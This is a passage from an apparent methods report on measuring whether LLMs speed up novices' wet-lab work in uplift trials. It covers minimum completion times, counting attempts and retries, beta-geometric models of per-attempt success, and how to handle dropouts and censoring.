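Amdahl's law can mislead for the same reason. In the earlier example of a three-day attempt, saving hands-on time could give at most a 1.5-fold speed-up, but that limit applies only when the number of attempts stays the same. Someone who needs three such attempts takes nine days. If help lets her succeed on the first, she takes three days, a threefold speed-up, even though she works no faster and the cells take just as long to grow.

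### Different methods and unequal waits

When a task can be done by methods with different waits, *F* should be the minimum time for the fastest permitted method, and it should be the same for every participant. Suppose that a flawless attempt takes 10 days by one method and 6 days by another. A participant in the internet arm uses the slower method and succeeds on day 12, and one in the LLM arm uses the faster method and succeeds on day 8. Setting *F* to 6 for both leaves 6 days and 2 days, which preserves the difference of 4 days. Subtracting each method's own minimum would leave 2 days for both, and the LLM would seem to have made no difference even though it may have helped the participant choose the faster method.

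AI might also find a permitted method that is faster than any the organizers knew about. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes to a molecular cloning protocol that improved its efficiency 79-fold. This doesn't show that anyone finished sooner, but it does show that AI can change the method itself. If a participant succeeds before *F* by a permitted method, *F* was too high, and the analyst should lower it for both arms and recompute the ratios. Setting the participant's negative time to zero would hide part of the gain, and excluding her would be worse. The organizers should also decide which shortcuts to permit, such as buying a ready-made component, before seeing who used them.

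Waits can also differ between people for reasons unrelated to method. In the screening study, the first 30 results arrived after 4 hours 15 minutes, and each further batch of 30 took another 1 hour 13 minutes. A participant whose sample was in the third batch would have waited almost two and a half hours longer than one whose sample was in the first. If staff order samples without regard to arm, these differences should roughly balance out between arms, and the analyst can leave them in as noise.

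Subtracting a separate wait for each participant can change the order of events. If Anna succeeds on day 20 after 12 days of waiting and Ben succeeds on day 18 after 6, Ben finished first. After the waits are subtracted, Anna's time is 8 days and Ben's is 12, so Anna comes first. *Analysis of follow-up data in large biobank cohorts* explains how the choice of time scale determines who is at risk when each event occurs, and therefore what the Cox model compares. Subtracting individual waits can therefore change the log-rank and Cox results too.

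The second problem is that participants influence their own waits. If someone handles cells roughly, fewer may survive, and the culture then takes longer to grow. The extra days appear in the incubator records as growth time, but better technique would have avoided them. If AI improves technique, subtracting each person's recorded growth time removes part of that benefit from the measurement.

An exception seems reasonable when the organizers know about an unequal wait in advance and the wait doesn't depend on what participants do. For example, if one group starts on Monday and another on Thursday, weekends may give them different minimum times. The analyst can calculate *F* for each starting day from the timetable, or compare the arms within each starting group and then combine the results.

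### Setting F from expert runs

Experienced scientists should carry out the task before the trial, with the same materials, laboratory hours and assays as the participants. The Los Alamos researchers did a simple version of this by having a technician first validate the task with the materials that participants would receive. Participants were told to expect the task to take about three days. For a trial that measures time, it would be better to have the experienced scientists complete several runs by each permitted method and record the hands-on time and the wait for each step.

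The runs should take place in the trial's own incubators if possible. According to *Laboratory automation, informatics, and artificial intelligence*, bacteria grow faster in closed incubators than in ones that staff open throughout the day, and *E. coli* and three other common bacteria grew 3 to 4 hours faster in an automated system than in a conventional one. Growth will probably be closer to the slower rate in a trial where dozens of novices open the doors. The designer can't look up the right waits, because Glover and colleagues describe the best incubation times as not well defined even for automated clinical laboratories.

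Researchers need to define with equal care when waits for outside tests begin and end. *Laboratory Automation in Clinical Microbiology* distinguishes the laboratory's view of reporting time, which starts when a sample arrives, from the doctor's, which starts when she takes the sample and ends when she receives the report. For *F*, the participant is in the doctor's position, so if a sequencing company needs 20 hours and the courier takes another 6, the wait is 26 hours.

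The average of the expert runs is too high a value for *F*, because experts make mistakes too. Suppose four runs take 12, 12, 13 and 15 days (invented figures). The average is 13, but two of the runs show that 12 is possible. Even 12 may be too high, since each run could have lost time at a different step. If the fastest safe times for each step, taken from any of the runs, add up to 11 days, 11 is a better estimate. The designer should then check this total against the timetable. If day 11 is a Sunday and the laboratory is closed, the earliest submission is on Monday and *F* goes back up to 12.

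An analyst can also check recorded waits against the cells' growth rate. If cells double once a day, an eightfold increase takes at least three days, so a recorded wait of two days would suggest an error in the log or a larger starting culture than the analyst assumed.

The trial also sets an upper limit on *F*, which can't be later than the earliest genuine success in either arm. That first success is a poor estimate of *F*, though, because it depends on luck and on the number of participants, and it may come from someone who lost several days.

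Because *F* is always somewhat uncertain, the analysis plan should name one main value and a plausible range for it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise an analyst could raise *F* until the ratio looked impressive. With averages of 30 and 24 days, the ratio depends on *F* as follows.

| *F* | Internet arm beyond *F* | LLM arm beyond *F* | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 6 days |
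| 6 days | 24 | 18 | 0.75 | 6 days |
| 9 days | 21 | 15 | 0.71 | 6 days |
| 12 days | 18 | 12 | 0.67 | 6 days |
| 15 days | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 6 days |

The ratio becomes more sensitive to *F* as *F* approaches the quicker arm's average, so an error of a few days in *F* matters most in tasks that consist largely of waiting. Subtracting *F* is also most attractive for these tasks. The difference in days should therefore be the main result, and the ratio of the times left after subtracting *F* should be secondary.

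Readers can run the same check on published results. Hong and colleagues give no minimum completion time for cell culture in the Active Site trial, but they report restricted means of 39.3 days for the internet arm and 33.3 for the LLM arm, up to a horizon of about 53 days. The LLM arm's mean is therefore 15% shorter (a ratio of 0.85) with nothing subtracted. After subtracting *F* from both means, it would be 20% shorter if *F* is 9 days and 25% shorter if *F* is 15, though both values are assumptions. Chance adds more uncertainty than the choice of *F*, because the 95% confidence interval for the six-day difference runs from about 1 day to 11.

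## Counting attempts and troubleshooting cycles

The minimum completion time is the time taken by someone who gets everything right on the first attempt. Few novices do, so much of the difference in calendar time between two arms probably comes from how many attempts people need and how long each failed attempt takes. To measure either, researchers must define an attempt, which is hard when participants run several cultures at once and throw some away without telling anyone.

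### What counts as an attempt

An attempt is one run at the task, from a defined start until the participant passes, fails or abandons it. Researchers could define the start in at least three ways.

| An attempt starts when the participant | Who records it | What the count gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requests materials | Staff | One request can supply several runs, and some requests lead to none |
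| Starts a culture or reaction | The participant, in a notebook | People may not write down their failures |
| Submits a sample | Staff | It leaves out every failure that nobody submitted |

Hong and colleagues scored outcomes in the Active Site trial for each submitted sample. This suits a blinded trial, because staff handle every sample themselves and don't have to rely on anyone's notes. But suppose Clara and David each start four cultures, one after another, and in both cases the first three die and the fourth passes. Clara notices that her first three are dying, throws them away and submits only the fourth. David submits all four. Counted by submissions, Clara succeeded at her first attempt and David at his fourth, although both needed four cultures.

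This would distort a comparison between arms if AI changes what people submit. About 60% of the LLM arm uploaded images for the models to analyze. A model that recognizes a dead culture in a photograph would reduce the number of failed submissions, and one that wrongly reassures people would increase it, even if the number of failed cultures stayed the same.

It is usually best to count a new attempt each time a participant starts a culture or reaction, because that is when the wait begins. Staff can check participants' notebooks against their own records, such as the number of frozen vials they hand out if every new culture needs a new vial.

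Trials also need a rule for counting parallel samples. The Active Site trial allowed simultaneous submissions, and participants could have several clones sequenced at once. A sensible rule is to count samples from the same start as one attempt, which passes if any of them passes, and to record how many there were. Four clones from one reaction would then be one attempt, since a mistake in the reaction will probably spoil all of them. Cultures that a participant starts together under the same plan can also count as one attempt, because they occupy the same days.

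How to count an abandoned run depends on why the participant abandoned it. If she discards a culture because it looks bad, the attempt failed on that day. If the trial ends while her cells are still growing, the attempt is censored. If she neglects a healthy culture because she is busy with another task, it makes sense to count a failure but give it a separate code, since this kind of failure is weak evidence about her technique.

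A participant who fails at the last step may repeat only that step, using material kept from an earlier stage. Counting this repeat as a full attempt makes attempts look shorter than they are, and leaving it out hides a failure. It is better to log the stage the participant went back to. Hong and colleagues divided each task into steps, which for cloning run from requesting materials to producing two correct plasmids, and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. A trial designer could record this for every attempt to see where each one failed.

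The log should also include what the participant changed. A troubleshooting cycle consists of a failed attempt, its diagnosis and the changed attempt that follows. A participant who repeats the same procedure has made another attempt but hasn't completed a cycle.

### Expected time with retries

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before. Let *N* be the expected number of failures before the first success. With probability *p* there are none. With probability 1 − *p* there is one failure, after which the participant is back where she began and can expect *N* more. So *N* = (1 − *p*)(1 + *N*), which gives *N* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. If a successful attempt takes $t_s$ days on average and a failed one takes $t_f$, the expected time to success is

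$$E[T] = t_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,t_f$$

With three-day attempts and *p* = 0.25, a participant can expect three failures and one success, which take 12 days in total. The table below uses invented figures to show what different kinds of help would do. It assumes the attempt from the previous section, with one day of work and two days of waiting.

| What the help does | *p* | Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Expected time |
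|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 3 days | 3 days | 12 days |
| Halves the hands-on time | 0.25 | 2.5 days | 2.5 days | 10 days |
| Reveals failures after one day | 0.25 | 3 days | 1 day | 6 days |
| Doubles the chance of success | 0.5 | 3 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Does both of the last two | 0.5 | 3 days | 1 day | 4 days |

Halving the hands-on time makes the whole project only 1.2 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. Doubling the chance of success makes it twice as fast, even though two thirds of every attempt is still waiting. When failures last as long as successes, the formula simplifies to *t*/*p*, so doubling *p* halves the total whether *t* is mostly work or mostly waiting. Fixed waits therefore reduce the benefit of help that speeds up the work, but not of help that prevents failures or reveals them early. If anything, longer waits increase the number of days such help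 saves. Because *p* can't exceed 1, even perfect advice leaves the three days of the successful attempt.

The table leaves out the time people spend diagnosing each failure. If each diagnosis takes a day, three failures add three days and the baseline becomes 15 days. Halving the diagnosis time would save a day and a half, much less than preventing one failure would save.

Computer scientists use the same formula to compare optimization algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem. An algorithm that gets stuck can restart from a new random point, much as a novice can thaw a new vial. Computer scientists usually call the measure expected running time. They estimate it by dividing the total time spent in all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. If 20 attempts take 60 days in total and five succeed, the estimate is 12 days per success. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and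 colleagues, 2016) describes a platform for benchmarking such algorithms and credits the analysis of this formula to a 2005 paper by Auger and Hansen.

*Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025) gives a shorter formula, the average time per run divided by the success rate, on the condition that successful and unsuccessful runs take similar times. The condition matters if the analyst has averaged only the successful runs. For example, if a quarter of attempts succeed, successes average three days and failures end after one day, 3/0.25 gives 12 days instead of the correct 6. The average over all attempts is 1.5 days, and 1.5/0.25 gives the correct 6 days.

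Dividing by the number of successes works badly when there are hardly any. *Where's Ben Nevis?* (2024), which tests algorithms on finding Britain's highest mountain in terrain data, warns of this problem with expected running time and adds a version of the measure that also gives credit for finding other high peaks. A trial could similarly give credit for intermediate steps, but the result would measure progress rather than completion. Hansen and colleagues point out that even 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from 0 in 15 at the 5% level.

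### Noticing failure early

In the table above, noticing failures after one day helps as much as doubling the chance of success, but novices may be bad at noticing them. Hong and colleagues mention that demonstration may teach people to judge cell health by eye better than text does. Someone who can't tell that her cells are dying may keep feeding them for days.

Early detection can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Suppose that a participant notices every failure after one day but also wrongly discards 20% of her good cultures then. Her chance of success per attempt falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so she can expect four discarded attempts of one day each and then a three-day success. That takes 7 days, one more than with perfect detection. She would have to discard 60% of her good cultures before her expected time rose back to 12 days.

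Hansen and colleagues note that an algorithm's result can depend heavily on when a failing run stops. They say this can be a disadvantage if the stopping rule is a trivial detail, or an advantage if it matters in practice. It matters in a laboratory, because knowing when to give up on a culture is part of the skill.

Participants can also guard against failure by starting two cultures at once. If each has a 25% chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. The expected time falls from 12 days to about 7, but the participant needs twice the materials and more hands-on time. An LLM that suggests this precaution could save more time than one that speeds up every step at the bench. However, the two cultures may not fail independently. If the participant feeds both from the same contaminated bottle, the second culture does not improve the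 chance of success.

### Tasks that need several passes in a row

Cell culture in the Active Site trial required three consecutive passages. Suppose that each stage succeeds with probability *q* and that any failure sends the participant back to the beginning. Let $E_k$ be the expected number of stages she has to work through to get *k* passes in a row. She first needs *k* − 1 in a row, which takes $E_{k-1}$ stages, and then one more stage. With probability 1 − *q* that stage fails and she starts over:

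$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + (1-q)E_k, \quad\text{so}\quad E_k = \frac{E_{k-1}+1}{q}$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this gives 1/*q* for one pass, 1/*q* + 1/*q*² for two, and so on. The sum is

$$E_k = \frac{1-q^k}{q^k(1-q)}$$

| Chance per stage, *q* | Chance of three passes without a failure | Expected stages if failure means starting over | Expected stages if she can repeat only the failed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
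| 0.5 | 12.5% | 14 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 4.77 | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 3.72 | 3.33 |

Improving *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about one stage, while improving it from 0.5 to 0.8 saves more than nine. If a stage takes three days (an invented figure), those savings are about three days and almost four weeks. Help should therefore shorten such a task most for people who are still unreliable at each stage, and much less for those who are already fairly good. The last column shows that someone who can return to her last good stage loses far less when a stage fails, so advice to keep spare cells may matter as much as advice on technique.

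The formula underestimates the total if starting over takes extra time. Suppose cells from a frozen vial need one extra stage to recover. The expected number of starts is 1/*q*³, which is 1.95 at *q* = 0.8 and 1.37 at *q* = 0.9, so the totals rise to 6.7 and 5.1 stages. Better technique then saves 1.6 stages, up from about 1.0.

The chance of passing may also differ between stages. In the Active Site trial, 58 people in the LLM arm managed at least one passage, and 53 of them (91%) completed the task. In the internet arm, 49 managed at least one passage, and 42 of them (86%) completed the task. These shares come after unlimited retries, so they are much higher than the chance of passing any single stage. Still, they suggest that getting a first culture to survive was the main obstacle, and that people who could do it once could usually learn to do it three times in a row. If so, a model with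 the same *q* at every stage would overstate how often people lose a culture at the third passage, when a loss sets them back furthest.

### How many attempts fit in a trial

The expected time assumes that a participant can keep trying indefinitely, but trials have a time limit. A 15-day trial has room for five three-day attempts. With *p* = 0.25, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Doubling *p* raises this to 97%. If *p* stays at 0.25 but failures take only one day, a participant can fail 12 times and still have three days for a 13th attempt, which raises the chance of success to 98%. Detecting failures early therefore raises the final success rate without changing the success rate per attempt.

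Unlimited retries also shrink the difference between arms. In the next table, where the numbers are again invented, each attempt has a 20% chance of success in the internet arm and a 40% chance in the AI arm.

| Attempts that fit | Internet arm | AI arm | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 3 | 49% | 78% | 1.61 | 30 points |
| 5 | 67% | 92% | 1.37 | 25 points |
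| 10 | 89% | 99% | 1.11 | 10 points |

AI doubles the chance of success per attempt in every row, but the ratio of final success rates falls towards 1 as the trial gets longer. The gap in percentage points first grows and then shrinks. A long trial of an easy task can therefore end with similar success rates in both arms, even though the AI arm needed half as many attempts.

The cell culture results show how large the effect might be. The final success rates were 55.3% in the internet arm and 68.8% in the LLM arm, a ratio of 1.25. If exactly five equal and independent attempts fit in the trial, and each succeeds with probability *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ must equal those rates. This gives *p* = 0.149 and *p* = 0.208, a ratio of 1.40 per attempt. This is only an illustration, since participants made different numbers of attempts and the attempts were surely not independent. However, the ratio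 per attempt doesn't depend much on the assumed number of attempts. It is 1.33 with two attempts and 1.42 with ten, and it can't exceed about 1.45 for any number.

Counting attempts only among people who succeed also hides most of the difference between the arms. With the same two values of *p*, people need on average 6.7 attempts in the internet arm and 4.8 in the LLM arm if they can continue indefinitely. Among those who succeed within five attempts, the averages are 2.7 and 2.5, because the calculation excludes everyone who would have needed six or more. The same problem could affect figures such as the median number of attempts to succeed that Hong and colleagues report for each task if, as the wording suggests, these cover only finishers.

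Attempts that begin too late to finish are censored and shouldn't be counted as failures. If a flawless attempt takes 12 days, one that begins on day 45 of a 53-day trial can't succeed, and counting it as a failure would make the chance of success per attempt look too low. Some participants will notice that they have run out of time and stop trying, so a drop in new attempts during the last two weeks doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost interest. Hansen and colleagues give a similar warning about algorithms, that times calculated from restarts are likely to look too pessimistic at or beyond the time limit when experimenters impose that limit only for the benchmark and fewer than half of the runs succeed.

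### Repeating the same mistake

These calculations all treat each attempt as independent of earlier ones. That is reasonable for an algorithm that restarts from a random point, but a novice carries her plan, notes and misunderstandings into the next attempt. The best evidence on this comes from a reanalysis of the Active Site cloning task, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez and colleagues from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND.

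To make the two plasmids, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original coding, 60 people in the LLM arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

The coding was too generous, because many people had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see which fragments each person had used in the last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

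| LLM arm, cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used a wrong combination of fragments in the last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right fragments with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used fragments and a method that could have worked | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

For 31 of the 60 people, the last attempt followed a wrong plan and would have failed however carefully they pipetted. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 20% of all who requested materials. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as the maximum possible success rate at the bench, since the people with the wrong plan might also have failed there. Because some people tried more than once, 41% isn't the chance of success per attempt. The figures cover only one arm, so they don't show whether LLMs made this planning error more or less common than searching the internet did.

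For someone who keeps using the wrong fragments, *p* is zero and the expected time with retries is infinite. But this mistake is very easy to detect. The participant, or a model given the right sequences, could find it before any bench work begins, which would save the whole attempt and every repetition of it. Preventing one wrong decision at the computer could help more than weeks of improvement in technique.

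A record of last attempts can't show how many people repeated one wrong combination and how many tried several. The difference matters because a person who tries a new combination each time may find the right one. To separate the two groups, an analyst would have to code the plan behind every attempt in the notebooks.

This kind of dependence can make a forecast based on first attempts badly wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 160 people attempt a task. Half have a plan that can't work and never change it. The other half have a sound plan and a 50% chance of success at each attempt.

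| Attempt | People who make it | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 4 | 90 | 5 | 6% |

Only 47% of participants succeed within four attempts, and the figure can never pass 50%, however many attempts they make. An analyst who saw only the first row would estimate *p* at 0.25 and predict that 68% would succeed within four. For three-day attempts, the true average time is 6 days for half the group and infinite for the other half, but the expected time formula would give 12 days with that estimate.

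### Why success per attempt can fall

The last column of that table gives the hazard per attempt instead of per day. It falls from 25% to 6% because the people with a sound plan succeeded and left, so a growing share of those who remained couldn't succeed. Each person's chance stayed the same, and the fall is not a sign that people were getting tired or discouraged.

Researchers who study how long couples take to conceive have dealt with this problem for decades, because each menstrual cycle is in effect one attempt. Yee's *betageometric*, a manual page for statistical software, includes an example data set in which 227 of 586 couples (39%) conceived in the first cycle. Among those still trying, the rates in the next three cycles were 34%, 31% and 26%. Yee reports very strong evidence against the assumption that every couple has the same chance of conceiving in every cycle.

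The standard model for such data is the beta-geometric, which Clarice Weinberg and Beth Gladen applied to comparisons of fertility in 1986. It assumes that each couple has a fixed chance of success per cycle but that the chance varies between couples according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance at the first attempt is μ = α/(α + β). Each failure tells us that a couple is a little more likely to be one with a low chance. Mathematically, it adds 1 to β, so after *s* failures the average among those who remain is

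$$\mu_s = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+s} = \frac{\mu}{1+s\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, use this form, in which θ measures how much the chances vary. If θ is zero, everyone has the same chance and the hazard stays flat. They note that a model which predicts from the start over one fixed period overestimates a couple's chance of conceiving if a doctor applies it again later, after the couples with better chances have left.

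Variation between people also makes the average time longer. Suppose α = 2 and β = 6 in a laboratory trial, so the average chance of success at the first attempt is 25%. The average chance among those who have not yet succeeded falls to 22% after one failure, 20% after two and 17% after four. If everyone had a constant 25% chance, success would take four attempts on average, or 12 days if each attempt takes three days. With this variation, the average is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) = 7 attempts, or 21 days, because a few people with very low chances need a great many attempts. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. This is one reason to be careful with the formula for expected time when novices differ a lot in skill.

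Some participants may have no chance of succeeding. *Fecundability and Sterility by Age* fits three models in turn to data on Japanese couples: one with a single chance for everyone in an age group, one in which chances vary, and one that adds a share of women who can't conceive. The third model resembles the cloning task, where some participants had a plan that couldn't work. In the example with 160 people, half have no chance at the start, and after four attempts, 80 of the 85 who still haven't succeeded have none. The comparison is imperfect because a participant can discover her mistake and switch to a sound plan, possibly with AI's help. A zero chance is also hard to distinguish from a very low one when people make only a few attempts.

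The hazard can fall even while participants are learning. Suppose that half of a group are quick learners who succeed 60% of the time at every attempt. The other half succeed 10% of the time at the first attempt, 15% at the second and 20% at the third. The group's success rate is 35% at the first attempt, 29% at the second and 27% at the third. The slow learners have doubled their chances, but the overall rate falls because the quick learners leave as they succeed.

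Conversely, fatigue or damaged confidence could lower people's chances, and the beta-geometric model would wrongly attribute the decline to differences between people. Since each person succeeds only once, you can't tell from the successes alone which explanation is right. Measurements taken at every attempt give better evidence. In cell culture, for example, an analyst can compare viability and cell counts to check whether a person's second culture was healthier than her first, even if both failed.

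### Comparing arms attempt by attempt

To estimate how much AI changes the chance of success per attempt, an analyst can fit a discrete-time hazard model. The data contain one row for each attempt. Someone who passes on her third attempt contributes three rows, marked fail, fail and pass, and someone who fails twice and then leaves contributes two. The analyst then runs an ordinary logistic regression on the rows:

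$$\log\frac{h_{ij}}{1-h_{ij}} = a_j + b\,x_i$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the chance that participant *i* succeeds at attempt *j* after failing at all earlier ones, $a_j$ sets the baseline for attempt *j*, and $x_i$ is 1 in the LLM arm and 0 in the internet arm. The effect of AI, $e^b$, is an odds ratio, which is further from 1 than the ratio of chances. With the illustrative chances of 0.149 and 0.208 from the cell culture example, the ratio of chances is 1.4 and the odds ratio is 1.5.

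The model can include people who made different numbers of attempts and people who never succeeded. But randomization makes the arms comparable only at the first attempt, because AI may change who is left to make a second. Suppose each arm has 800 people, half of them quick learners and half slow. In the internet arm, quick learners have a 60% chance of success at every attempt and slow learners have a 10% chance. AI raises both chances by half, to 90% and 15%.

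| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed at the first attempt | 280 of 800 (35%) | 420 of 800 (53%) |
| Succeed at the second attempt, of those who failed the first | 132 of 520 (25%) | 87 of 380 (23%) |

AI helps every participant at every attempt, but the AI arm does slightly worse at the second attempt because almost all of its quick learners have already succeeded, while 160 quick learners in the internet arm are still trying. Estimating a single effect for all attempts would mix the first-attempt and second-attempt comparisons and understate how much AI helps.

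The clearest measure is the difference between arms in the proportion who succeed at the first attempt, counting people who never start as not having succeeded. For later attempts, an analyst can allow for differences in skill with a beta-geometric model in which the average chance of success, μ, depends on the arm. Van Eekelen and colleagues similarly let μ depend on a woman's age and how long the couple had been trying to conceive, but they had data on 4,999 couples and simulated samples of 6,000. A trial with 150 people can estimate only roughly how much the chance of success varies between people, and the result will depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

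Models of success per attempt also leave out how long each attempt takes. If AI helps people notice failures a week earlier but doesn't change the chance of success per attempt, the odds ratio is 1 even though people finish sooner. Readers can see this kind of help only if a trial reports the number of days per attempt, for both successful and failed attempts, alongside the success rate per attempt.

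## Handling participants who never succeed

A participant who fails at every attempt has no time to success, but the analyst still has to include her in the comparison. How to do so depends on why she never succeeded. She may still have been trying when the trial ended, or she may have left early or stayed but given up.

### Still trying, gone or given up

A participant who was still trying to succeed on the last day of the trial is censored by design. The organizers chose that day in advance, so it is unrelated to how well she was doing, and the record of her progress up to then is complete.

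Censoring at the end of the trial is unrelated to skill only if everyone's clock starts at the same time. If the clock starts when each participant becomes eligible for the task, people who qualify late have less time before the trial ends and are probably also slower at the task, so the censoring is related to skill.

Participants may leave a trial early for reasons related to their chance of success. Suppose two people leave on day 15 without succeeding, one because she is moving to another city and the other because she is discouraged that her cells keep dying. Their records look the same, but the discouraged participant would probably have done worse than average if she had stayed. Statisticians call this informative dropout, because the departure is evidence about the missing outcome.

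A participant who stays in the laboratory but stops working on the task has no missing outcome data. Staff would have accepted a sample from her on any day, and she never submitted one that passed. She should remain in the denominator until the horizon. Censoring her on the day she gave up would be a mistake, because it would replace a known failure with a guess that she would have done as well as the people who kept trying.

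| Why there is no success | What staff know | Is the reason related to her chance of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Still trying at the horizon | No success up to the horizon | No, if all clocks start together |
| Left the trial | No success up to the day she left | Possibly |
| Stayed but gave up | No success up to the horizon | Probably, but no outcome is missing |

Skilled participants may also give up. In a trial with several tasks, they may sensibly drop one to finish another. AI might influence that decision, so the decision is part of what the trial measures.

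### Why an average of the successes misleads

An invented example shows how misleading it can be to average only the times of participants who succeeded. In each of two arms, ten people have 50 days to succeed.

| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which someone succeeded | 10, 12, 20, 30 | 10, 12, 20, 30, 40, 45, 48 |
| People without success by day 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean time among successes | 18.0 days | 29.3 days |

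The AI arm has the same successes as the internet arm up to day 30 and then three more. Yet its average time to success, counting only participants who succeeded, is 11 days longer, so the better arm looks slower. The median for the same participants has the same problem, at 16 days in the internet arm and 30 in the AI arm.

The error also grows as the trial gets longer, because each additional success in the AI arm raises that arm's average and makes AI look worse. If the trial had ended on day 35, both averages would have been 18.0 days. The AI arm's average rises to 22.4 days if the trial ends on day 42, 26.2 if it ends on day 46 and 29.3 if it ends on day 50.

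The average among successes describes how long the successful people in one arm took, which may help in planning the next trial. It can't measure the effect of AI, because AI influences who succeeds, so the four successful people in one arm are not comparable with the seven in the other.

### Censoring leavers or counting them as failures

An analyst who keeps everyone in the comparison still has to decide whether to censor dropouts on the day they left or count them as unsuccessful up to the horizon.

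Suppose that three of the six people in the internet arm who never succeeded had left early, all on the same day. If the analyst counts them as failures, the arm's success rate is 40% no matter when they left, but if the analyst censors them, the Kaplan–Meier estimate depends on the day they left.

| Day the three people left | Estimated success by day 50, leavers censored | Success by day 50, leavers counted as failures |
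|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 40% |
| 25 | 47.5% | 40% |
| 35 | 40% | 40% |

Suppose an arm has ten participants, of whom four succeed and three leave without succeeding. If the three leave on day 5, before anyone has succeeded, censoring them gives the same estimate as never having enrolled them, which is four successes out of seven. If they leave on day 35, after the last success, censoring them makes no difference, and the estimate is four out of ten. The earlier participants leave, the more the estimate relies on the assumption that they would have done as well as those who stayed.

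The AI arm's success rate is 70%, so its lead is 30 percentage points if the leavers count as failures and 13 points if the analyst censors them on day 5. If they left because their cultures kept dying, 13 points understates the effect of AI, which may help partly by keeping people from quitting. If they left for unrelated reasons, 30 points probably overstates the effect, because some of them might have succeeded had they stayed. Counting leavers as failures gives a conservative estimate of each arm's success rate, but not necessarily of the difference between arms.

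### Deciding which question to ask

Drug trials face the same choice, and their standard guidance is the International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). Under this guidance, researchers should define the estimand before they choose a statistical method and specify how it deals with intercurrent events, which are events after treatment begins that change what an outcome means or whether it exists.

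ICH distinguishes stopping the treatment from leaving the study. If a participant stops using the LLM but keeps working in the laboratory, she has had an intercurrent event, and staff can still see whether she succeeds. If she leaves the trial, her later outcomes are missing data. If she has not yet succeeded when the trial ends, that is also a missing-data problem, not an intercurrent event.

A summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists five strategies for handling intercurrent events. In an uplift trial, these strategies would lead to the following questions.

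| Strategy | Question it answers in an uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How soon do people given AI succeed, whether or not they keep using it? |
| Hypothetical | How soon would they have succeeded if nobody had left? |
| Composite | How many people both stay and succeed? |
| While on treatment | How often do people succeed during the time they take part? |
| Principal stratum | How much does AI help the kind of person who would have stayed in either arm? |

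Nobody can identify the people in the last row, because each participant is in only one arm and we can't observe whether she would have stayed in the other. The hypothetical strategy also relies on something we can't observe, which is what leavers would have done if they had stayed.

ICH allows researchers to define events by their reasons and to treat each reason differently. A trial could censor a participant who moved to another city and count one who quit after repeated failures as unsuccessful. This seems better than a single rule for everybody, provided staff record the reasons well. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends documenting each participant's reasons as fully as possible, because they help analysts make sensible assumptions.

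The reasons participants give for dropping out may not be the real ones, since it's easier to write "my schedule changed" on a form than "I was failing". A committee that doesn't know who was in which arm could compare each stated reason with the participant's notebook. If a participant says her schedule changed, but her last three cultures died in the two weeks before she left, it might be safer to count her as unsuccessful.

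### The two choices in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues counted participants who left as failures in the success rates but censored them in the analysis of time to success. In ICH's terms, the first is a treatment policy strategy and the second is a hypothetical strategy.

Their success rates can be calculated without guessing what participants who left would have done. Using them means treating leaving as a legitimate part of how an arm performs, so someone who quits for a summer job counts the same as someone who never learns to keep cells alive. For people who left the laboratory, this is close to the composite strategy, because nobody observed what they would have done afterwards.

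The time analysis makes the usual Kaplan–Meier assumption that participants who left would have done as well as those who stayed in the same arm. If they would have done worse, the bias could favor either arm, depending on which arm lost more struggling participants and how early they left.

For someone asking about misuse, neither choice is clearly right. The trial paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, so their reasons for staying or leaving differed from those of a real actor. A determined actor wouldn't stop because the university term was starting, which favors the hypothetical question. But he might well stop after weeks of dead cultures, in which case counting leavers as failures is more accurate.

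Hong and colleagues also analyzed a per-protocol set of people who took part as planned, meaning they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeded at all five tasks. The set excluded 12 people in the internet arm and 13 in the LLM arm. Not all 25 left early, and some may have stayed to the end but missed too many sessions. Average attendance was 37 sessions overall and 38.9 within the set, which implies that the 25 attended about 27 sessions on average, or between 24 and 30 allowing for rounding.

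Some participants outside the per-protocol set also succeeded. In cell culture, 53 people in the LLM arm succeeded, 51 of them in the per-protocol set, so two of the 13 people outside it must have succeeded. In the internet arm, 42 people succeeded, 40 of them in the per-protocol set, so two of the 12 outside it must have succeeded. Participants who left can therefore be counted as failures only on tasks they hadn't already completed.

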